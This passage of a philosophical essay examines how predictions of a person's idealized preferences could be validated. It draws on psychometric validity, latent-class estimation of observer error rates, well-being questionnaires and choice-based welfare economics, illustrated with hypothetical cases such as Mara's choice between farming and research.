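Campbell and Fiske introduced psychology's standard check for shared bias in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, which is agreement between very different ways. They treat this as a matter of degree. Asking Mara the same question in different words, as in the tests for genuine preferences, is close to the reliability end, while comparing her answer with what she does on her free days is closer to the validity end.

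Agreement between different measures of the same trait is called convergent validity. Validation also requires discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits should not agree too much. To check both, researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated with the test's measure of courtesy at only 0.13. So the ratings depended much more on who was giving them than on the trait, perhaps because children gave good marks to classmates they liked.

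Tests can also agree with one another because they measure something broader than intended. In a 1936 study, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.29 to 0.40, with parts of a mental alertness test that used different kinds of task. The modest agreement among the social intelligence scores was therefore not evidence that social intelligence is a separate ability.

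Researchers could do something similar with a hundred people in Mara's position, using both an interview and a diary to ask each person about two unrelated decisions, such as taking over a family business and moving abroad. If the interview answers about the two decisions correlated at 0.6, but the interview and diary answers about the business correlated at only 0.2, the interview would probably be measuring something like people's willingness to please the interviewer.

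This check can detect that a method influences the answers without an idealization theory, but deciding whether the influence is a fault requires one. Campbell and Fiske say that the distinction between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A tendency to agree with every statement spoils most questionnaires, but a researcher studying acquiescence wants to measure it. Likewise, if grief moves all of Ruth's answers in one direction, one team would want to remove its effect and the other would say that it is part of what she wants.

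### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how often observers are wrong without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for medical records. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists judged the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with an estimate of each patient's true condition, for instance the majority's opinion. It uses these estimates to calculate how often each observer errs, uses the error rates to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

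A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three proxies give yes-or-no verdicts, each is as likely to be wrong when the right answer is yes as when it is no, and their errors are independent. For each proxy, let *c* be the share of its verdicts that are right minus the share that are wrong. Two proxies agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement equals the product of their *c* values.

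If proxies 1 and 2 agree for 74% of people, 1 and 3 for 66%, and 2 and 3 for 62%, the products *c*₁*c*₂, *c*₁*c*₃ and *c*₂*c*₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve proxy 1 and dividing by the third gives *c*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *c*₁ is 0.8 and proxy 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for proxy 2 and 70% for proxy 3, and none of these estimates requires knowing the right answer for anyone.

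However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, so the data fit equally well if the proxies are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Researchers therefore have to assume that the proxies are right more often than wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity in behaviour, which cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their opposites.

Real observers may make one kind of mistake more often than the other, so the general method estimates two error rates for each proxy. With three proxies, that makes six unknowns, and the share of people for whom the true answer is yes is the seventh. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%. Seven of the frequencies are therefore independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns.

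Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, apply this to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three found it in 34 men, none found it in 1,513, and they disagreed about the other 145. From these patterns, Walter and Irwig estimate that 5.4% of the men had the condition and that the radiologists missed about 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases, though with wide margins of error. Treating the majority's opinion as correct would have lowered the estimated miss rates to 15%, 25% and 16%.

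With only two tests, there are too few observed frequencies to estimate all the unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, solve this by giving both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns if each test has the same error rates in both populations. That condition could easily fail for idealized verdicts, since a day's reading about farming may mislead people from the city more often than people who grew up on a farm.

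All these methods also assume that, given the true answer, one observer's mistake does not make another's more likely. Walter and Irwig warn that this is often doubtful, since doctors with similar training may misjudge the same patients. If they do, the extra agreement makes them look more accurate than they are, and a doctor who does not share their mistakes may seem less skilful. With three observers, there are as many unknowns as frequencies, so the assumption cannot be tested. A fourth observer would provide fifteen frequencies for nine unknowns, which allows a test, though the test may miss moderate violations. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, conclude that the estimates have no basis when the assumption fails and caution against using the approach in practice.

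### What the proxies have in common

Idealized verdicts would pose a further difficulty even if the independence assumption passed every test. Suppose a hundred thousand people face a decision like Mara's, and most want to seem dutiful to whoever is asking. Three proxies each give the dutiful answer 90% of the time, and they depart from it independently. The dutiful answer matches the idealized verdict for 60% of people.

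The method would estimate each proxy's accuracy at 90%, which is correct for the dutiful answer. But each proxy would match the idealized verdict only 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), if its departures from the dutiful answer are unrelated to whether that answer is right. A unanimous verdict would almost always be the dutiful answer, so it would be right about 60% of the time. Adding more proxies of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because their errors really are independent once we know the dutiful answer. The method accurately estimates what the proxies have in common, but nothing in the data shows that this is the idealized verdict.

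*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a similar situation. A psychologist tests patients for compulsive rigidity by counting the dots in their copies of a drawing, and checks the test against a psychiatrist's ratings. When asked why one easy-going patient counted as rigid, the psychiatrist mentions that the patient straightened a desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than the dot count. If several such tests agree with the psychiatrist, Cronbach and Meehl say, the proper conclusion is that all of them "assess some common factor".

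They recommend identifying the factor by testing a theory about it. They use the word "construct" for an attribute that researchers suppose people have, such as proneness to anxiety. A theory of anxiety predicts that scores on a good anxiety test will be related to how tense people seem to their friends and how badly a painful electric shock disrupts their thinking, but not to their social class. The more varied the successful predictions are, the harder it is to explain them all by another attribute.

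This improves on counting agreements. In the example of the dutiful answers, researchers could test the rival explanation by asking some people anonymously, since a wish to seem dutiful should influence anonymous answers less. But Cronbach and Meehl accept a limit on their method that closely resembles the circularity critic's conclusion. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes hidden hostility, evidence that a test measures aggressiveness may convince only one of them. They write that someone who rejects the theory behind a test "cannot accept the author's validation".

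### Questionnaires about well-being

Researchers who study happiness and life satisfaction already validate their questionnaires in this way, so their results give some idea of how well it works for measuring what is good for someone. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) think the method is defensible in principle, and they compare it with how scientists developed thermometers and the concept of temperature together. They object that in practice researchers rely on statistics and avoid the theoretical questions.

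One of their examples is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to judge their lives in five questions. Its developers found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the answers. They also found a correlation of 0.43, which is adequate by the standards of the field, between the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois and ratings from a long interview about how active and interested in learning they were.

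Alexandrova and Haybron object that such tests exclude very little. Almost everything people associate with a good life correlates with almost everything else, so two questionnaires can both show plausible correlations even if they imply different things about what matters. In one global survey, people's judgments of their lives correlated more with material prosperity, while their feelings correlated more with things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Some researchers prefer the life judgments because they respond more to income and good government. But if well-being consists in pleasant experience, as hedonists believe, the same difference might be a reason to prefer the questions about feelings. Researchers cannot use the correlations to decide which questionnaire is better, because the dispute is about which correlations a good one should have.

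The other example is PANAS, a twenty-item questionnaire about mood. It asks whether people feel alert, attentive or determined, but not whether they feel joyful, sad, anxious or calm. Its developers used statistics to reduce a long list of English mood words to a shorter one that gave much the same results. A word could stay on the list because it had distinctive correlations, even if the feeling mattered little to anyone's life. Alexandrova and Haybron propose that validation should also consider normative validity, meaning whether a measure respects what is important about the thing it measures.

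One reply is that careless researchers are at fault, not the method. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network of predictions, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. More rigorous tests would probably eliminate some bad questionnaires, but they would not settle the dispute between life judgments and feelings, because each side could test its measures against a different network of predictions and pass.

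A defender of current practice might also say that normative validity brings back the disagreement that the statistics were meant to avoid, since philosophers disagree about how important life satisfaction is. Alexandrova and Haybron admit this, and their minimum requirement is only that it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being gives any importance to what it measures. Researchers could meet this requirement without choosing a theory, and it would exclude a proxy such as what Mara says on Tuesdays. It wouldn't exclude any of the serious proxies for her idealized verdict, because at least one theory supports each of them.

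A more radical doubt concerns the whole approach. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (2023) argues that construct validation cannot answer sceptics who hold a form of methodological non-naturalism, roughly the view that theories of well-being should not be judged by the methods of empirical science. Such sceptics would find it irrelevant that a questionnaire fits well with everything else psychologists know about happiness. This seems right, though the same evidence could still persuade people who already accept that a person's good has something to do with what they want and feel.

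### The assumption most proxies share

The main objection to relying on agreement is that most validation proxies, including briefings, delays and deliberative polls, depend on the assumption that a verdict improves when people know more and think longer. If that is wrong for some decisions, the proxies could agree and all be wrong. Ruth might choose the simpler funeral after reading a leaflet, after waiting a month, and after talking with other widows, each time because thinking about costs and guests had distracted her from what she cared about.

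Wimsatt describes a case in which scientists were misled like this. By the 1970s, biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, which is natural selection between groups instead of individuals. The models differed in many ways, but nearly all implied that group selection would rarely matter. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

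Wade went back to twelve of the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. For example, one assumption allowed groups to differ in how long they survived but not in how fast they produced new groups. Every model made at least three of the assumptions, and five models made all of them. The modellers had not conspired, and some were sympathetic to group selection. Wimsatt thinks they shared a habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals. Philosophers and psychologists could easily share a habit of overrating reflection, because reflecting is part of their work.

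Researchers can respond by choosing a proxy that does not depend on the suspect assumption. In the earlier calculation, three proxies that shared a bias half the time had a 76% chance of being right when they agreed. If a fourth proxy with the same bias also agreed, the probability would fall slightly, to about 75%, because agreement among four proxies is more likely to come from the bias than agreement among three. But if the fourth proxy is also right 70% of the time and is free of the bias, its agreement raises the probability to about 88%, and its disagreement lowers it to about 58%.

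This suggests choosing each new proxy by asking what else could explain the agreement so far. Schupbach argues that purely formal definitions of diverse evidence, such as those based on independent probabilities, are unsatisfactory, and offers an account based on explanation instead. If reflection might explain why Mara's considered verdicts agree, a useful new proxy would be a choice she makes without reflecting, such as which jobs she turns to first on a free morning.

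A proxy can be evidence about what would happen under a theory's conditions without meeting those conditions, so unreflective behaviour can count as evidence even though supporters of full information may call it worthless. A+ knows everything about Mara, including what holds her attention, and would probably take that into account when advising her. So even Railton could give some weight to how she spends her free mornings, though he might think this proxy is right less than 70% of the time. If he thought it was right only half the time, its agreement with the other proxies would leave his opinion unchanged.

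Critics can always look for a deeper assumption that the new set of proxies shares. They may well find one, and no finite set can rule out every possibility. But they have to say what the assumption is and why it would push all the proxies towards the same answer. The objection that the proxies might all be wrong is too general, because it applies equally to sight and touch. It is much better to object that the proxies all come from people who want to seem dutiful, because researchers can test that.

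### When proxies disagree

Proxies often disagree, and some may still be good when they do. Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations when two measures of a trait fail to agree. Both may be inadequate, one may be measuring something else, or there may be no single trait, so that people respond differently in each situation. For idealized verdicts, the third explanation would mean that Mara has no single answer that holds under all the conditions that theories recommend. She might have one answer after reflecting and another after farming.

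If one proxy disagrees with the others, that is weak evidence that it is the faulty one. In the X-ray study, the second radiologist differed most from the others, and Walter and Irwig say that this radiologist may have been less accurate or may have used different criteria. The same pattern could arise if the other two shared some errors. Similarly, if two reflective proxies favour research and a year's experience favours the farm, the experience-based proxy may be less accurate or rest on different criteria, or the two reflective proxies may share some errors.

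Wimsatt is more hopeful about disagreements, because we can learn from them about both the instruments and the thing being measured. If two instruments give different readings of one object, the difference must come from how they interact with it, and we can look for the cause. He adds that this works only if both instruments are measuring the same thing, and only in proportion to what we already know about it. Researchers know a fair amount about how hunger or a misleading leaflet affects answers, but much less about why two calm, well-informed verdicts would differ.

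Past success can sometimes show which proxy to trust. Cronbach and Meehl mention that Alfred Binet's intelligence test was first accepted because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists trusted the test enough to look for an explanation of the teachers' opinions. The test had gained this authority because its results fit many other findings. A validation proxy could gain some authority in the same way, for example by repeatedly exposing mistakes that people later acknowledged, but only among those who agree that these were mistakes.

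### Four proxies for Mara

Researchers who want to check the prediction that Mara would choose the farm could use four proxies that rely on different things.

| Proxy | What it relies on | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed verdict: what Mara says after reading the accounts, working on the farm for a week and sleeping well | An accurate picture and time to reflect | Her idea of what she ought to want |
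| Diary: her answers when a phone asks, at random times in both places, whether she would rather be doing something else | Her reactions at the time, without an overall judgment | Novelty, weather and tiredness |
| Past conduct: what work she chose when she was free to choose | Lasting concerns that show in what people do | Old constraints, or changes in her since then |
| Colleague's opinion: what a former colleague with no stake in the decision thinks would suit her | An outsider's view of what she overlooks | The colleague's own love of research |

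The predictor has already read twenty years of her letters, so the researchers should not use those letters as evidence of her past conduct. If she exaggerated her homesickness in them, the same error would affect both the prediction and the proxy, and they would appear to confirm each other. For the same reason, the colleague should not see the diary or hear the informed verdict. Even then, the four proxies would not be fully independent, since the colleague's opinion probably depends on some of the same past conduct.

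The researchers should also decide in advance which option each possible result would favour. For example, they might count the diary as evidence for the farm if, after equally long stays in both places, Mara wished she were elsewhere less often at the farm than in the laboratory. They cannot use Mara's results alone to estimate how accurate the proxies are, because one person provides only one pattern of answers. They would need many people facing similar decisions, and even then they would learn only how well each proxy detects what all four proxies have in common.

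Suppose the diary points to the farm, while the informed verdict, the past conduct and the colleague's view point to research. The farm's novelty is an obvious explanation, so the researchers could repeat the diary during a second and third stay. If Mara gradually becomes as restless on the farm as in the laboratory, they have a reason to discount the first result. If she doesn't, the other three proxies may all reflect her picture of herself as a scientist, which the diary mostly avoids. The researchers could test this by asking her to judge anonymous descriptions of the two working lives before she realizes they describe her own options. If her verdict still favours research, the remaining disagreement is probably about whether contentment during the day matters more than a considered view of one's life, and further measurements of Mara would not resolve it.

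If all four favour research, the defender of the predictor has to find a fault that could affect a considered verdict, a diary, years of conduct and a colleague's opinion in the same way. One possible fault is that all four depend on Mara as she has been so far, apart from a few weeks on the farm. Hawkins would point out that she might come to value farming only after it had changed her. The researchers could examine this by looking for people with similar results who took over a farm anyway, and finding out how many changed in that way.

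## Claiming only what holds under every admissible condition

If Mara's diary points to the farm and her considered verdict points to research, researchers can avoid deciding which to believe. They can list every set of conditions that somebody could reasonably defend (the admissible conditions) and make claims only about people whose verdict is the same under all of them.

Suppose that the right set of idealizing conditions is on the list, although nobody knows which it is. If Mara would choose the farm under every set on the list, she would choose it under the right one. Researchers who knew this would know her idealized verdict without picking an idealization theory. Unlike the argument from agreeing proxies, this one works even if the sets of conditions have much in common. It does assume that the list includes the right set, but this is a much weaker assumption than that a particular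 theory is correct.

### A rule that never overrules a choice

Economists have worked out this approach in the most detail. They usually infer what is good for people from the choices those people make, which becomes difficult when people's choices change with the circumstances. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) address this problem without looking for a true preference behind the choices. In their view, choices arguably deserve respect "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

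They describe each choice by the options available and by an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside evaluator treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples are the time of the choice, how the options are presented, and which option is the default. The *welfare-relevant domain* is the set of choice situations the evaluator is willing to take guidance from. Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y in any situation in the domain where x is available.

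Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating ancillary conditions from features of the options by asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if your sister picks it for you, so its colour is a feature of the option. Your mood when choosing would play no part if she chose instead, so it is an ancillary condition. By this test, the tiredness Mara would feel on winter mornings at the farm is a feature of the farming option, while her tiredness when she decides is an ancillary condition.

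The rule can leave some options unranked even when there are no ancillary conditions. Suppose someone chooses a over b, b over c and c over a when offered two options at a time, but chooses a when offered all three. Then a ranks above b, and b above c. But a and c are unranked, because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available.

However, the ranking can never be circular. If a ranked above b, b above c and c above a, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because an option ranked above it would also be available. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that the domain includes a choice from every finite set of options and that the person always chooses something.

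They also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without overruling a choice. A rule that ranked more pairs would have to place some x above some y even though the person, in a situation that counts, chose y when x was available.

### Three verdicts against one

The rule applies to Mara's case if we treat the admissible conditions as ancillary conditions. Suppose she chooses the farm after a week of talks with her family, after a week working there, and after a two-week holiday, but chooses research after a month alone with the accounts. She has chosen each option when the other was available, so the rule does not rank them.

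Bernheim and Rangel consider going with the choice made under the majority of conditions, and give two reasons against it. First, the count depends on how we divide up the conditions. If we split the month with the accounts into a month with paper accounts, a month with a spreadsheet and a month with an accountant on the telephone, and Mara chooses research each time, the count is tied at three each. Second, an unusual condition may be the best one for making the decision. The month alone may have been the only time Mara understood the debts.

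Asking Mara which of the four verdicts she trusts doesn't help either, because she has to answer under some condition. Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice between choices as one more choice. Adding that choice to the domain can't create a ranking unless we also decide that it outranks the others. Justifying that decision by a further choice would lead back to Carlsmith's regress.

Researchers could restore a ranking by excluding the fourth set of conditions, since the other three all favor the farm. But they need a reason to exclude it, and some reasons are much better than others. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude situations in which people misunderstand what they are choosing between. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left, see no traffic, and step in front of a car coming from the right. That choice doesn't show that the visitors wanted to be hit. Similarly, if the accounts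 listed the same loan twice, Mara misunderstood her options, because the farm had less debt than she thought. Anyone can check the accounts for this error, whatever they think about idealization.

Suppose instead that the accounts were correct, and researchers want to exclude the month because Mara was alone and lost sight of what the farm means to her family. This reason depends on a view about the right social setting for her decision, which idealization theories disagree about. Bernheim and Rangel describe a similar dispute about people who choose one thing in advance and another later. Some would discount the later choice because temptation distorted it. Others would discount the earlier choice because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

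Some circularity therefore returns, but researchers have to defend one exclusion instead of a whole theory. Disputing that exclusion doesn't change the conclusions about anyone who gives the same answer under all four sets of conditions. Bernheim and Rangel suggest classifying doubtful situations as provisionally suspect, so that a critic can include them again and see which rankings disappear.

### Purified preferences

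Many economists want a fuller ranking than this. When someone's choices conflict, these economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who supports the approach, calls it *preference purification*.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a proposal for how a doctor could choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical medical gambles, but the answers are inconsistent. The doctor would use them to estimate how far the patient distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses, set both distortions to zero, and act on the corrected preferences. This procedure predicts an idealized verdict, and the idealizing conditions come from a particular theory of rational choice.

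Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes an *inner rational agent*, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with the person's decisions. Economists who purify preferences do not explain how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be complete. In a 1990 experiment, students who could sell a mug they had just received valued it at $7.12 (the median), while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. There seems to be no good reason for such a large difference, but that does not show which valuation is mistaken.

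They develop the point with Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes as Joe but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Yet these facts may not settle which is better overall, and if they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. If rationality required him to have a fixed preference, he might have to invent one, and it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along.

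Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Their objection concerns cases where nothing like the size of the bill provides an independent standard for judging the choice.

One reply is that purification does not need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, bases purification on structural rationality, which is roughly how a person's attitudes ought to fit together. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also finds it more plausible to see purified preferences as those a person ought to have, given what they care about, than as those already inside them.

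But Thoma argues that purification still fails for many people. Someone looking for a flat may care about both a short commute and being close to nature without having settled how much commuting a nearby wood is worth. Even if rationality requires them to settle on a consistent preference, that doesn't mean it requires a particular one, and until they settle on one, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them. Economists who fill the gap may use their own values, for example by assuming that people really prefer the healthier snack, and may correct people who weren't making a mistake.

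Thoma's argument is more worrying for predictors, because Thoma grants that people should be consistent. A predictor that has to output "farm" or "research" will output one even if nothing about Mara settles the matter. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can leave the two unranked, which Thoma counts in its favour. Infante and colleagues find the rule rather unhelpful as it stands, and they point out that excluding suspect choices is itself a way of purifying the data. That is true, but the rule excludes only the choices that somebody has given a reason to exclude.

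### When each person answers only once

To apply the rule to Mara, researchers need her verdict under every admissible condition. They can rarely get this, since a year on the farm would affect whatever she said afterwards. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, make a similar complaint about Bernheim and Rangel's approach, because economists usually see each person choose only once. The paper shows what economists can still infer about a group.

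Their data come from an American company that changed how employees joined its pension plan. At first, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1% took part. Later, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. Goldin and Reck call such a difference in presentation a *frame*, and they make four assumptions:

1. What employees prefer does not depend on the frame.
2. Which frame an employee faced is unrelated to what they would have chosen under either.
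3. Employees who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
4. The frame never pushes anyone the wrong way, so nobody would sign up when they had to but opt out if already enrolled.

The 49.1% who signed up on their own would also have stayed in the plan if the company had enrolled them. The 14.1% who opted out would not have signed up. An estimated 63.2% of employees therefore choose consistently, and 77.7% of those (49.1 / 63.2) prefer to take part. The other 36.8% follow the default, so their choices do not show what they prefer. The share of all employees who prefer the plan could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%. Without the fourth assumption, Goldin and Reck can say only that it is at least 35.0%.

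A single figure requires a further assumption about the people who follow the default. If they have the same preferences as everyone else, the figure is 77.7%. Goldin and Reck doubt this assumption, because groups with more consistent employees also contained more who preferred the plan. The same data give 75.0% if people who follow the default match only other employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, and 69.2% under a model in which people make an active choice only when enough is at stake for them.

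Two of the assumptions are harder to accept for idealized verdicts. The first requires researchers to say that a condition is only a frame. That is easy for a pension default, but Ruth would deny that her grief is only a frame for choosing her husband's funeral. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that the third fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. For example, some employees may stay out of the plan under both defaults because they care too little about their future.

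### Idealized selves who disagree

Carlsmith considers a similar caution about whole idealized selves. Perhaps all reasonable ways of idealizing a person lead to much the same values, so that it hardly matters which we use. He thinks this would be convenient but doesn't guarantee it. If they don't converge, he suggests that we may be able to tolerate the indeterminacy, just as we accept that some people really are bald even though nobody can say exactly how little hair that takes.

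Idealized selves who differ widely can also reject some of the same options. Carlsmith's idealized selves might value things he can't now understand and weigh them differently, but he thinks no remotely plausible one would want him to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. He can therefore call these mistakes without knowing which self is the right one. Likewise, people who can't agree on a voting procedure may all reject one that would make everybody lose horribly.

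Suppose Mara could also keep her research post and run the farm at weekends. She chooses the farm under some of the four sets of conditions and research under others, but she never chooses the weekend arrangement when either of the others is available. So both rank above it, although neither ranks above the other. This may disappoint her brother, but it is useful to him if he was about to propose the weekend arrangement.

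Carlsmith is less strict than Bernheim and Rangel. He allows that a few idealized selves might disagree with the rest, and he seems willing to give the majority some weight. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, a single eccentric self could block a ranking. Some sequence of drugs and hypnosis would probably make Mara prefer bricks to both farming and research, so if every possible self counted, the rule would support almost no rankings. Carlsmith avoids this with the words "remotely plausible", which exclude some selves from the start. Excluding hypnosis is easy to defend, and Rosati's second tier would do it, but excluding a month alone with the accounts is harder to defend.

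### Scoring a predictor that can abstain

Under this approach, a predictor can claim that Mara would choose the farm under every admissible condition, claim that she would choose research under every admissible condition, or abstain. A single contrary verdict refutes either claim, but confirming one requires a matching verdict under every condition. Since researchers cannot give her ten years of farming, a claim may pass every available check and still be false.

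When to abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong claim. Suppose a right claim scores one point, a wrong one loses four, and an abstention scores zero. A claim with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%.

High confidence about each set of conditions may not justify a claim about all of them. Suppose the predictor gives a 90% chance that Mara would choose research under each of four sets of conditions. If her answers are independent, the chance that she would choose it under all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the predictor should abstain. The chance could be as low as 60% if she would never reject research under more than one set, or as high as 90% if she would choose it under either all four or none. The predictor therefore has to forecast how her answers depend on one another as well as what each one would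 be.

In the earlier example of a hundred people, predictor A did better when judged by a day's reading, and predictor B did better when judged by a year's experience. If a prediction counts as correct only when it holds under both conditions, the two predictors tie, because each is right about 55 people and wrong about the other 45. Suppose researchers now let the predictors abstain.

| | Right claims | Wrong claims | Abstentions |
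|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Predictor B | 54 | 36 | 10 |

If a wrong claim loses as many points as a right one gains, A scores 40 and B scores 18. B would win only if a wrong claim lost less than about 15% of the points a right one gained. Researchers need both columns of claims, since a predictor that always abstained would never be wrong. They also have to set the penalty for wrong claims, but people with different theories of idealization could agree on it. A surgeon who will operate based on a claim should want a heavier penalty than a friend only giving advice.

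A predictor may abstain because it cannot forecast Mara's answers or because it forecasts that they will differ between conditions. Researchers should record these two reasons separately. "Her answer will depend on whether she decides alone" is also a prediction, and two opposite verdicts, one reached alone and one with others, are enough to confirm it. It might also help Mara more than a confident answer would, because it shows her what she has to think about.

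Some overconfidence is detectable even when each person answers only once. In the pension data, the default changed participation by 36.8 percentage points, so at least 36.8% of employees must have been sensitive to it. Any employees who moved the opposite way would raise that minimum. At most 63.2% of employees therefore had an unchanging choice, and a predictor that assigned one to 80% of employees would be wrong about at least 16.8% of all employees. This calculation requires only the second of Goldin and Reck's assumptions.

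### When few verdicts survive

Adding a condition can remove rankings but never create them. If each new condition changed the answer of one in ten of the people who still had a ranking, only about 35 people in a hundred would have one after ten conditions. The remaining cases would mostly be easy ones that rarely need a predictor, like the man with the petrol once someone has told him what is in the bottle.

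Researchers will then be tempted to shorten the list until it yields a verdict. As with Mara's own list of conditions, they should fix it in advance and exclude a condition only for a reason that would apply equally had the result been the opposite. A duplicated loan in the accounts is such a reason. "She was too far from her family" may be one too, but someone should ask whether the researchers would have said so if Mara had come back from her month alone wanting the farm.

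People who consult the predictor often have to decide even when it abstains. A daughter at the hospital has to choose, because withholding the operation is also a decision. If her father's verdict would have varied with the conditions, the choice has to rest on something else, such as his chances of recovery. Thoma thinks economists may appeal to objective values when a person's own attitudes don't settle the question, provided they do so openly and under democratic control. The doctors could at least tell the daughter that they are recommending the operation on medical grounds and do not know that her father would have wanted it.

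Bernheim and Rangel offer another way to fill the gap for people whose own choices are nearly all suspect, as they may be in Alzheimer's disease. An evaluator could substitute the choices of people who reason normally but are otherwise similar, for example in what they enjoy or in what they choose when their reasoning isn't in doubt. For the woman who once identified with her intellect and now enjoys her garden, the evaluator could look for people who wrote the same instructions she did or people who take the same pleasure in gardening and music, and the two groups might well choose differently.
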